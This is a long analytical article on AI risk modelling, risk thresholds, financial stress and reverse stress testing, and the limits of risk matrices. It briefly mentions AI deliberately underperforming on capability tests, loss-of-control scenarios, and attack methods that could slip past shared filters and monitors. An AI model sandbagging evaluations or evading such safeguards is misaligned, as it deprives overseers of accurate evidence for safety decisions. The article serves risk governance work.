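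The team compared the baseline with the AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. With the October 2025 AI, expected annual damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and deceptive emails had the largest proportional increase. Expected damage was generally higher still with the hypothetical AI. More attackers, better odds of success and greater damage each mattered in some scenarios, but none dominated overall.

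In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell because, according to the language model, current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, which lowers an average by removing the tail of rare, large losses. A loss that is usually $1 million but is $100 million one time in 100 averages about $2 million. Overlooking the rare case cuts the estimate to $1 million, even if AI has changed nothing.

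In the ransomware scenario, a language model simulating experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the simulation multiplies the estimates, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. A minority of very high values also pulled the average of the humans' results above the middle half of those results.

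The human estimates are not a firm standard either. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty.

The result for deceptive emails, the largest increase in the study, deserves particular caution. Both benchmarks test technical hacking rather than the ability to deceive people, so this result depends on a language model's guess about that ability. All nine risk models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

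Nobody has yet shown that such estimates are accurate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes checking the language model's estimates against real outcomes as an unresolved challenge. Murray is one of the paper's authors, so this assessment comes partly from the team itself.

One possible test is to publish predictions before an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Security companies could also check the team's forecast that moderately skilled gangs will each carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI can solve every task in one of the benchmarks. But a rise in attacks would be hard to interpret, because AI models keep improving while the number and type of attacks change for other reasons.

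### Starting from the system, and pathways without numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts with the AI system instead of an attack. Nuclear and aerospace engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment to trace how a complex system could fail and estimate how likely each failure is. The AI version covers a system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the actions its surroundings allow it to take, and the parts of society it could affect. For each one, assessors ask what harm could follow if the system performed well and if it performed badly. They trace the routes between system and harm in both directions.

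They estimate the probability of a harmful scenario as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

If the developer put these at 50%, 10% and 10%, the result would be 0.5%, the same as the register's figure for risk D. The assessors then place the result in a likelihood band and combine it with a severity level in a ten-level risk matrix. So this method also ends in a matrix, but its likelihood bands span orders of magnitude and have stated odds, which avoids some of the faults of a five-row grid.

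Starting from the system makes it easier to notice a harm that has never happened. The scenario method favours attacks that are already common. Murray and colleagues defend this by arguing that new kinds of attack probably account for little of the risk over the next 12 months. They also warn that the systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

Other researchers map the routes to harm without quantifying them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six risks, including cyberattacks, conflict between states, and sudden and gradual loss of control over AI. Each map runs from a hazard to an event to its consequences. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with dangerous abilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

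Chin also classifies each risk on seven dimensions, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether the harm develops linearly. A small supply chain disruption can develop nonlinearly if it sets off feedback that spreads it much further. Multiplying the probabilities of a fixed series of steps leaves out such feedback. A map can show the feedback and where a safeguard would break the chain of events, but a company can't determine from maps of two risks which risk deserves more money.

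Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that researchers often develop scenarios and estimates separately. The cyber models are an attempt to combine the two.

### Biological attacks and loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe their method also suits biological weapons and loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years at least gives an upper limit on the baseline rate. The limit is loose, since by the rule of three even 20 years without an attack would be compatible with 0.15 attacks a year.

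Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates how much the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise if AI raised the share of science undergraduates capable of the necessary laboratory work by ten percentage points. A developer can use such an estimate to work out in advance what an uplift study's result would imply. The estimate is weak in the step from laboratory success to an actual attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out.

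Loss of control has no baseline, because people cannot lose control of an AI system that doesn't exist. In the three-step table, the first column would contain only zeros, so a sixfold increase would have no meaning. The analyst must instead estimate the absolute probability of each step, without historical cases to inform either the probabilities or the list of scenarios.

### What the estimates leave out

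A risk total that covers only the listed scenarios is too low if any are missing. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse of the most capable AI are immature and that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too large but not that a system is safe.

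Benchmark scores measure whether an AI has an ability, not how likely anyone is to use it or what damage would follow. They can also understate the ability, because the testers did not try hard enough or because the AI deliberately performed badly. A single understated score would lower the estimates for many steps in many scenarios at once. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of this error to outweigh every other input once risk models include it.

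Data on attacks is also sparse. Victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and criminals mostly publicize their successes, so analysts lack the data on failed attacks that they need to calculate a success rate. Some workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building on such data, because the extra detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

Dependence between the inputs also changes both the overall estimate and how confident a board should be in it. Five inputs have ten pairs that could be correlated, and ten inputs have 45. Most models assume independence, but an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. If the errors in the risk D example were all in the same direction, the 90% range would widen to between about 0.04% and 9% a year. With lognormal errors, the expected number of catastrophes per century would also rise,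 from about 0.9 to 2.5.

A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram of which events influence which others, with probabilities for each event under every combination of its causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), another paper led by Krystal Jackson, proposes using a network that includes both attacks and defences to judge whether a cyber threat has crossed a limit. But the number of probabilities grows quickly. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot include feedback loops, such as attackers adapting to a new defence.

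Any such risk model goes out of date because AI changes rapidly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, solved about 20% of the tasks in one of the hacking benchmarks, and by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Linking the estimates to benchmark scores was meant to let analysts update them just by looking up the new score. But once AI can solve every task, the benchmark can't distinguish a stronger AI model from a weaker one. The workshop's participants generally agreed that risk models should be updated when a new AI model or kind of attack appears, not only on a fixed schedule.

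### Setting a numerical limit

Supporters of these models want to compare the models' results with a risk threshold, a stated maximum level of risk that a developer or society will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss such limits in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Campos and colleagues (2025) have proposed a framework for managing AI risk that borrows from nuclear power and aviation. The argument for both is that a developer that never measures risk cannot show how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient.

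In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Because the limit is per flight hour, the number of permitted failures grows with the amount of flying. If 10,000 aircraft were always in the air, one failure every 11 years would reach the limit. A limit for AI would have to specify whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry.

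The developer's board has set a limit of 0.01% a year for losses over $100 billion. In the three-step example, the model adds 0.5 percentage points of risk if every group has full access to it. To meet the limit, the safeguards can fail against at most 2% of the groups. If the scenario represents only a quarter of all the ways to cause such a loss, it can use only a quarter of the limit, and the safeguards can fail against at most 0.5%. If the estimate of the added risk is also four times too low, the figure falls to about 0.1%. To determine whether the company is within its limit, the board would need to know how often the safeguards fail, what share of the ways to cause such a loss the scenario represents, and how far off the risk estimate could be.

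The developer could use the estimates less directly, by working out the benchmark score at which the risk would reach the limit and setting its capability threshold well below that score. It would then base each release decision on a test that others can repeat, and use the estimates to justify the threshold.

Somebody must also choose the limit on the probability of harm. A developer has a commercial reason to choose a high one, and most of the people who would bear the harm have no say in the choice. California's SB-53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk, which it defines by events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the definition does not set an acceptable probability for such events. A legislature or regulator would have more authority to set one, though it would depend on developers for much of the evidence.

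Some workshop participants thought developers should build the basic models and outsiders should check them. They also discussed an international body like the IPCC, which compares independently built climate models, but noted that governments have been able to pressure the IPCC to understate risks. Touzet and colleagues favour firm guarantees against outcomes that society considers unacceptable, and probability estimates for the rest. Guarantees avoid disputes over probabilities, but nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose AI system will never contribute to an unacceptable outcome.

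### The same judgements in a matrix

A manager who gives risk D a likelihood rating of 1 has also made assumptions about how many groups will try, how hard each step is and how much the model helps, but the matrix does not record them. If one director thinks the probability is 0.5% and another thinks it is 5%, they may find from the three-step table that they disagree only about the number of groups, which an intelligence agency might be able to tell them. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason to publish numbers they do not yet trust. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold is also much easier to disprove than a forecast of a "significant" rise.

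This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but it does not make the final probability reliable. The estimates are safer to use for comparing safeguards. Suppose one safeguard reduces the chance of completing step 1 from 20% to 10%, and another reduces step 2 from 15% to 12%. The first lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe from 0.6% to 0.3%, and the second lowers it to 0.48%. If there are really ten times as many groups, both benefits are about ten times as large, and the first safeguard is still better. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that whether several models rank the same measures highest may matter more than the accuracy of any one model's total.

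Models that agree on a ranking of safeguards can still mislead if they all omit the same scenario, because their estimates would leave out the benefit of a safeguard against it. An error that doesn't change the ranking can also affect whether a developer appears to meet a risk limit. For example, an estimate of 0.009% does not show that a company is within a limit of 0.01% if the true figure could easily be four times as high.

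## Stress tests and reverse stress tests

Analysts can start a stress test or a reverse stress test without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, even when a board cannot tell whether it is 0.009% or 0.04%. In a stress test, they choose a severe scenario and trace the losses, while in a reverse stress test, they start with a specific failure and look for what would cause it.

### From a scenario to its losses

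In a typical bank stress test, the supervisor chooses a severe scenario, such as several years of falling house prices and rising unemployment. Analysts estimate how many borrowers would default and how much income the bank would lose, then subtract the losses from the bank's capital and compare the remainder with the required minimum. US supervisors tested the 19 largest banks this way in 2009. According to *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), most observers found the results credible, largely because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that failed the test and could not raise its own.

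Insurers use the same approach for disasters. Lloyd's of London is a market where groups of insurers, called syndicates, sell cover. Its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* include a compulsory set of events, and every syndicate must estimate how much it would lose in each one. It doesn't have to estimate how likely the events are. Lloyd's uses the loss estimates to test each syndicate and the market as a whole. Under its 2026 guidelines, a syndicate with its own risk model must keep its loss from a scenario below 80% of the sum of its required capital and forecast profit. After reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy, the loss must be below 30% of that sum.

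Giving everyone the same scenario also exposes a concentration of risk that separate risk registers would not show. For example, a regulator could ask every AI developer what it would lose if one shared contractor were compromised, then add up the answers.

For the invented AI developer, a stress test might assume that the outage, the data breach and the copyright settlement all happen in one quarter, at a cost of $365 million. If the company had only $300 million in cash, it would have to find another $65 million quickly, even if it were worth $50 billion. Risk D, the catastrophic misuse of a model, would clearly bankrupt the company, so a test of D is more useful for answering practical questions than for estimating losses. It could examine how long the company would take to shut off the model and who would warn the authorities.

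### From a failure to its causes

In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) had 110 banks run a reverse test on geopolitical risk. As the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains, the central bank set the outcome, a fall of at least three percentage points in a bank's capital ratio (its highest-quality capital as a share of its assets, weighted by risk). Each bank then took four steps:

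1. It chose geopolitical events that could cause a fall that large.
2. It modelled how those events would reach its loans and income.
3. It estimated the effect on its cash and its operations.
4. It described how it would respond, without assuming any new government support.

Some banks lost three points only under shocks more severe than the historical record makes plausible. The ECB points out that such a bank might be very safe or might have models that barely react to bad news. Many banks also planned similar rescue measures, which would work less well if they all used them at once, a problem no bank could have discovered from its own test. The ECB told banks to check whether their plans were realistic, but did not design the exercise to change their capital requirements directly.

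A reverse stress test needs a careful definition of failure. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) turns the ECB's exercise into a formal model, but its formula defines failure as a 3% fall in the capital ratio instead of the ECB's target of a three-percentage-point fall. A bank that starts at 15% would fail at 14.55% under the formula and at 12% under the ECB's target.

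### The most plausible way to lose a given amount

Many scenarios can cause the same loss, so analysts often look for the most plausible one. In the simplest case, the vector x of risk-factor changes is jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix S, which describes how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. The vector w gives the loss per unit change in each factor, so the total loss is w′x.

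A scenario is most plausible where the normal density is highest, which is where x′S⁻¹x is smallest. The square root of this quantity is the Mahalanobis distance, which *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) uses to measure plausibility. Minimizing x′S⁻¹x subject to w′x = k makes x proportional to Sw, and the required loss k then fixes its length:

x* = k·Sw/(w′Sw).

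Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, give the same result in a slightly more general form.

Suppose a bank loses $30 million for each standard deviation that house prices fall and $10 million for each standard deviation that interest rates rise, and fails if it loses $100 million. With no correlation, Sw is (30, 10) and w′Sw is 1,000, so x* is (3, 1). If the correlation is 0.8, Sw becomes (38, 34) and w′Sw becomes 1,480. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

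| Correlation between falling house prices and rising rates | Fall in house prices | Change in interest rates | Chance of losing at least $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | up 1.00 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.8 | 2.57 | up 2.30 | 1 in 210 |
| −0.5 | 3.57 | down 0.71 | 1 in 13,000 |

With a correlation of 0.8, rates usually rise when house prices fall, so a smaller fall in prices is enough for the bank to fail. With a correlation of −0.5, the most plausible failure involves falling rates, which help the bank a little. The correlation could be positive or negative, since higher rates can push house prices down, but a central bank may also cut rates in a slump. The banks in the ECB's exercise included both rising and falling rates in their scenarios.

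The analyst still relies on probability, because the covariance matrix implies a probability of failure even though the formula does not take one as an input. This implied probability varies by a factor of about 60 in the last column.

The most plausible scenario may be only slightly more likely than others that cause the same loss. If house prices and rates are uncorrelated, a 3.2 standard deviation fall in house prices with a 0.4 standard deviation rise in rates also costs $100 million, and its probability density is 82% of the most plausible scenario's. Glasserman and colleagues warn against relying on one scenario. Hurlin and colleagues collect all scenarios nearly as likely as the most plausible one, since they may involve quite different events.

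Similar arithmetic can complete a scenario when a supervisor has chosen only one shock, a problem that *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2026) addresses. For example, if house prices fall by 3 standard deviations and the correlation between falling prices and rising interest rates is 0.8, the most plausible rise in rates is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 standard deviations.

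Real markets have heavier tails than the normal distribution. To estimate the most likely scenario in which losses exceed the threshold, Glasserman and colleagues therefore average the past scenarios in which they did, then scale the average down by 14–20% for typical market data. This requires a record of such losses, or of smaller ones from which to extrapolate, and the developer has neither for risk D.

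### A reverse test at the AI developer

The developer has to run its reverse test by discussion instead. It first names an outcome it will not accept, such as an attack that kills more than 1,000 people and that the attackers could not have carried out without its model. That threshold is far below the 50,000 deaths assumed for risk D, so the test also covers smaller versions of the same disaster. Staff then work backwards to identify what would have to fail for the outcome to occur.

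| What fails | What the company had assumed | Warning sign | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release miss a dangerous ability | Its list of dangerous tasks is complete | An outside tester finds a task that is not on the list | The release |
| The filter lets a dangerous request through | Attackers' requests resemble the list | One method gets past both the filter and the monitor | Access to the affected ability |
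| The monitor misses the attacker's account | The same list is complete, and staff read alerts the same day | Alerts wait more than 48 hours | New accounts |
| Thieves copy the model | Only approved staff can reach its weights | A large data transfer that nobody can explain | All access to the weights |

The first three safeguards all depend on one list of dangerous tasks, so an attack method missing from the list could get past all three. Because the list is a common cause of failure, the company might learn more by paying outsiders to find gaps in it than by adding a second filter built from it. Thieves with their own copy of the model would avoid both the filter and the monitor.

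The company also has to decide who can stop work and who can restart it. If the head of sales can overrule a stop, the warning signs are only advisory. An older rule from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority required a firm's senior management or governing body to review and approve its reverse stress tests. A developer's board could likewise approve the stopping rules before a particular release creates pressure to weaken them.

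### Exercises on AI catastrophe

Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an October report by the news site Axios, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies working through what would follow a disaster. The executives consider a cyberattack most likely, perhaps one that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* covers the same exercises but relies on Axios, so it is not independent confirmation.

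The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress and influencing the laws that might follow, so it stress-tests the industry's political position. Neither article reports that a company added a safeguard or delayed a release because of an exercise, although companies may have done so privately.

The research organization RAND runs exercises for governments. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games about losing control of AI, held between June 2025 and February 2026. In each game, players face a crisis where AI has advanced faster than governments can manage it, and they must propose immediate and longer-term responses. In seven other RAND games, players acted as US policymakers while China exploited public anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond. They also found that state and local officials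 might face the attack first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

A third set of games, on economic disruption, led RAND to recommend emergency spending powers that governments approve in advance and activate once job losses pass a set level. These powers resemble the developer's stopping rules because officials agree on the trigger before the crisis. RAND's summaries do not report that any government has adopted such recommendations. The games are weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis, since the economic and societal games lasted two hours and the designers chose the threat. They are better evidence of gaps, such as a decision that no agency has clear authority to make.

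### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

The most detailed evidence on how a stress test can fail comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee US mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, OFHEO, tested whether they had enough capital to withstand ten years of housing trouble. Both reported more than enough in all 24 quarters that the test was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

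Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Even with the actual path of house prices as an input, the model predicted at the end of 2007 that about 0.5% of these mortgages would default within two years, but about 2% did.

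OFHEO's scenario was also mild. House prices fell by 11% in the scenario and by 18% in reality. The scenario also had prices rising for the first ten quarters, when new loans are increasingly likely to default. The table shows when each version of the test would first have required more than the legal minimum capital for these mortgages.

| Version of the test | First warning |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's model and scenario | third quarter of 2008 |
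| Model updated every quarter | fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated model with extra data, such as credit scores and local unemployment | second quarter of 2007 |
| The same, with the actual fall in house prices | third quarter of 2006 |

The last row overstates how well the test could have done, because the researchers knew how far prices would fall. They add that a scenario milder than the eventual crisis doesn't prove that a test was badly designed, since holding enough capital to survive anything might cost more than it is worth. The failure to update the model is harder to excuse. Even the researchers' best version of the test would have shown the companies to be safe until 2006, because OFHEO tested only existing loans. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it tested only its current model while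 training a more capable one.

OFHEO had little freedom to improve the test. The law required it to publish enough detail for anyone with the data to run the test, so it published every equation. Any important change then required a new round of public rulemaking, and the two companies had powerful allies in Congress, which controlled OFHEO's budget. Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure turned the test into a "compliance exercise" and would have let the companies take risks that the model did not capture. They did not measure how much of this risk the companies took.

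Supervisors can make a test harder to learn in advance by withholding part of it. According to the LMA (2026), the association for firms in the Lloyd's market, the PRA ran a live "fire drill" for insurers in May and released new developments in the scenario over three weeks. Withholding details tests whether staff can respond to surprises, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scenario beforehand. Lloyd's also updates its list of disasters, and in January an LMA panel reviewed work on new scenarios that include a limited war in the South China Sea. Syndicates also report on two further scenarios, which Lloyd's requires them to describe in words for 2027.

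### Choosing among scenarios

Choosing how severe a scenario should be usually still requires a judgment about likelihood. The ECB chose a fall of three percentage points because the typical fall in past banking crises was 2.25 to 2.5. Risk D has no such benchmark, so a "severe but plausible" scenario depends on someone's opinion of what is plausible.

A list of scenarios also has no order of priority. The developer's reverse test identified two scenarios, an attack through a customer's account and an attack with a stolen model, but did not show which to prevent first. To address this problem, the PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* rule requires banks to assess the likelihood of the events that would make their business plans fail, and then to act if the risk of failure is unacceptably high.

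Without such an assessment, teams tend to choose the most vivid scenario. About a quarter of the banks in the ECB's exercise named a conflict in the Middle East, and the AI executives concentrated on cyberattacks. Both choices may be sensible, but a team that spends a day on a detailed power cut scenario has less time for a slow biological attack. Adding detail also makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. Lloyd's values scenarios for encouraging creative thinking, not for predicting outcomes. As a precaution, separate groups can write their scenarios before they see anyone else's.

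Spending decisions also need an estimate of likelihood, but it can be rough. Suppose the developer's stopping rules cause four false alarms a year, each of which closes part of the service for three days at $2 million a day. The rules then cost $24 million a year. Measured by expected loss, they break even if they lower the annual probability of a $500 billion catastrophe by 0.0048 percentage points, or about one in 21,000. To do that, they have to prevent about one catastrophe in 100 if D's annual probability is 0.5%, or about one in ten if it is 0.05%. If the board believed the rules would prevent at least one in ten, it could approve them without knowing which probability is correct. But if D's probability were one in a million, even rules that always worked would cost more than they saved.

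## Why organizations keep using matrices

Cox published his critique in 2008, yet companies, armed forces and health services still use matrices. Defenders say critics misunderstand the tool's purpose. Another explanation is that a completed matrix lets an organization prove to an auditor or a court that it considered its risks, whether or not it reduced them.

### The defenders' case

In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) defends the tool. He is a security risk consultant who has run many workshops and sells risk assessment software. He says a matrix starts a discussion, keeps it focused and directs managers to the most important risks, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts Cox's criticisms but replies that a matrix is meant to give only a rough order, since it hardly matters which risk is third and which is fourth if all of the top ten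 get attention.

One of Talbot's examples is a leaking pipe that makes a kitchen floor slippery. The assessors first call an injury "unlikely". Then they check the incident reports, find more than seven cases in ten years, and realize that an internal committee would look into another one, so they raise the rating from "very low" to "low". Filling in the matrix was useful because it made them check the records. But as Talbot points out, calling a plumber is cheap, so the company should fix the pipe whatever the rating.

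Matrices are also quick. If each rating takes five minutes, the invented AI developer could rate 200 risks in about 17 hours. A single scenario in the AI risk models that Murray and colleagues built could take an expert up to a month of part-time work. Matrices save less time compared with Hubbard and Seiersen's simplest method, which requires only a probability and a range of losses, because choosing between "1–5%" and "5–20%" already takes most of the thought needed to estimate a probability.

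The claim that matrices can screen out trivial risks is well supported. On the developer's grid, a risk in seven of the eight green cells cannot have an expected loss above $1 million a year. In the eighth, which covers a chance under 1% of losing $100 million to $1 billion, the limit is $10 million. If the ratings are right, the company can set aside any single green risk without overlooking a large expected loss, though it still has to watch how many it sets aside. Red and amber ratings are much less informative.

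Some defenders of matrices want to improve them. In *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015), the risk researcher Nijs Jan Duijm accepts many of the criticisms and gives advice on scales and colours. He also suggests an alternative, a diagram with continuous axes, which lets a company show its risks visually without sorting them into cells. If the axes were logarithmic, risk D (the catastrophic misuse of a model), with a 0.5% chance of losing $500 billion, would appear far from a risk with a 0.5% chance of losing $2 billion.

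### Which claims researchers have tested

Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, concedes that there is little research on the benefits he describes. JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published scientific studies showing that matrices improve risk decisions and found none. Few people seem to have checked whether matrices help, so the question remains open.

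Consistency between assessors is easier to test. Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar or even identical rankings if they define their scales and risks precisely. He recommends that every entry name a consequence, an asset, a source and an event. An entry such as "compromise of sensitive information" could mean espionage by a competitor or a briefcase stolen from a car, which differ in likelihood, severity and what would prevent them. The UK's National Health Service, in guidance quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, says a matrix should give consistent results when staff from different roles use it.

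David Ball and John Watt found much less agreement in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (2013). Assessors rating hazards in public leisure activities, including travel, gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attributed the differences partly to people's beliefs and worldviews, which a clearer scale would not change. Their study does not show whether Talbot's four-part descriptions would help, but a company could find out by having several teams rate the same 20 descriptions. Teams would probably disagree more about Risk D than about a leisure hazard, because nobody has experience of it.

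Talbot also argues that critics pick badly designed matrices and study them in isolation. He calls Thomas and colleagues' drilling example a "fool's errand" because it lists events such as a blowout without their sources or full consequences. But Thomas and colleagues took the example from a trade magazine, and most of the oil and gas papers they reviewed promoted matrices as best practice while colouring the cells inconsistently, according to JPT. If experts who recommend matrices design them badly, ordinary users probably do too.

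Talbot's own advice shows how easily this happens. In the 2017 article, which he updated in 2023, he adds the two ratings and says that multiplying them would give the same functional results. But in the developer's register, adding the ratings ties the data breach with risk D, while multiplying them ranks the breach higher. In the 2023 article, Talbot says that multiplying the ratings sets a matrix up to fail.

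He is less persuasive when he cites the number of successful organizations that use matrices. Unsuccessful ones use them too, and he found no evidence linking matrix use to an organization's long-term survival. He is more persuasive about spending. Under ISO 31000, managers choose what to do in a later step, when they can compare costs and benefits. Ball and Watt, whom Vatanpour and colleagues quote, agree that the best use of resources depends on far more than likelihood and consequence. According to JPT, however, most companies in the oil industry require staff to mitigate every risk in the red area. Part of the spending is then decided before anyone compares the options.

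### What the standards require

Few standards require organizations to use a matrix, but many make it the easiest way to comply. The table shows what each document requires and, separately, what role the matrix has in it.

| Document | What it requires | Place of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, US military systems | A severity category, a probability level and a risk level for each hazard | Required, though a programme can get approval for its own version |
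| RA1210, UK military aviation | Named risk owners who stay accountable for risks to life | Risk owners "should" use a standard matrix |
| ISO 14971, medical devices | The manufacturer's own criteria for acceptable risk | Optional, with examples in the guidance |
| The UN aviation agency's *Safety Management Manual* | The manual is guidance for meeting safety management rules | An example that organizations can adapt |
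| IEC 31010, risk assessment in general | Nothing, because it is a guide to techniques | One of dozens of techniques |

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *RA1210*, risk owners "shall" remain accountable, but using the matrix is only an "acceptable means of compliance". An officer could propose another method, but would then have to persuade the regulator that it was good enough, a step that using the matrix avoids.

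Recommendations can also become custom. JPT reports that the American Petroleum Institute and NORSOK, the Norwegian petroleum industry's standards body, recommend matrices. NORSOK intends its standards to replace oil companies' own specifications as far as possible and to serve as references in official regulations. Many engineers then simply use the bands in their company's best-practice document.

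Rules about who may accept a risk also create demand for matrices. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP815 Element 4* (2026) requires commanders and managers to pass a risk upwards if its level is higher than they have authority to accept. This requires agreed levels of risk, which a matrix provides. A loss exceedance curve could be used in the same way only after someone had set limits on it for each rank.

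Standards bodies know about the tool's faults. The 2009 international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists two strengths of the matrix, that it is relatively easy to use and quickly sorts risks by significance. Its limitations are that:

- one matrix may not suit every part of an organization;
- it is hard to define the scales unambiguously;
- ratings are very subjective and vary significantly between raters;
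- nobody can add the risks up, for example by deciding how many low risks equal a medium one;
- it is difficult to compare different kinds of consequence.

The 2019 edition, IEC 31010:2019, adds several more. The assessor must choose one consequence value even when the possible consequences cover a wide range. A properly calibrated matrix needs likelihoods so low that people struggle to imagine them. The rating also depends on how finely the assessor divides a risk. These are serious problems for risk D, and a company that cites the standard in support of its matrix should have to address them.

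Some official procedures call for an estimate of combined risk, which a matrix can't provide. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Risk Estimation* (2021) tells project teams to determine the likelihood and consequences of each hazard and also "the overall aggregation of Safety Risk" for the project. Rating every hazard on a matrix completes only the first of these tasks.

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of harm to list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate and control the risk. An AI developer that followed this rule would not have to put risk D in the lowest likelihood row just because it had never happened.

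No published account seems to compare a company's or regulator's results before and after it dropped its matrices. The Basel Committee abandoned quantitative modelling of operational risk, not matrices.

### A record of diligence

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organizations increasingly manage the risk of blame and therefore prefer processes that leave records an outsider can inspect. This would explain why they keep using matrices whether or not matrices work. *The risk management of nothing* (2009), which Power wrote after the financial crisis, argues that company-wide risk management had come to emphasize such records and had failed to represent how institutions depended on one another.

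A matrix suits this purpose because an auditor who knows nothing about AI can check that each of the developer's 50 risks has a rating, an owner and a recent date, but cannot check whether 0.5% is the right probability for risk D. Power's argument is an interpretation of how institutions developed, and he does not measure how often managers fill in a register to protect themselves.

Testimony from accident inquiries gives this explanation some support. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled what a former railway inspector told Lord Cullen after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector said that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground. The inspector also said that they seldom asked whether the safety case, the documented argument that an operation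 is acceptably safe, was adequate.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studies plans for disasters that nobody knew how to control. He calls them "fantasy documents" because they rest on little experience and serve mainly to persuade people that an organization is in control. His cases include plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, and recovering from a nuclear war. Planners made such events look manageable by comparing them to familiar ones. A heat map does something similar when it puts risk D on the same grid as a service outage. Clarke's detailed case studies show that such documents exist, but not what share of plans they make up.

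Power and Clarke mostly discuss outside audiences, whereas Hubbard's "analysis placebo" describes users who feel that an analysis has improved their decisions when it has not. A 1965 experiment by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp shows how this can happen. He gave 32 people a patient's case history in four instalments and asked the same multiple-choice questions after each one. Their accuracy barely changed, from 26% to 28%, but their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Nobody in the experiment used a matrix, so it does not show that this effect explains the tool's popularity.

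*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) defines an activity as probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. Investigators can apply this definition to a particular meeting or report. Regulators often assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger. A director could check this for the developer by asking what result would have moved risk D out of the bottom row. If nobody can name one, the rating is not evidence of safety.

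Rae and Alexander looked for such activities in four major accidents. Studying accidents makes the problem easier to see but doesn't show how common it is, because nobody investigates organizations without accidents in the same depth. Rae and Alexander also warn that evidence that looks obvious afterwards may not have been obvious at the time.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

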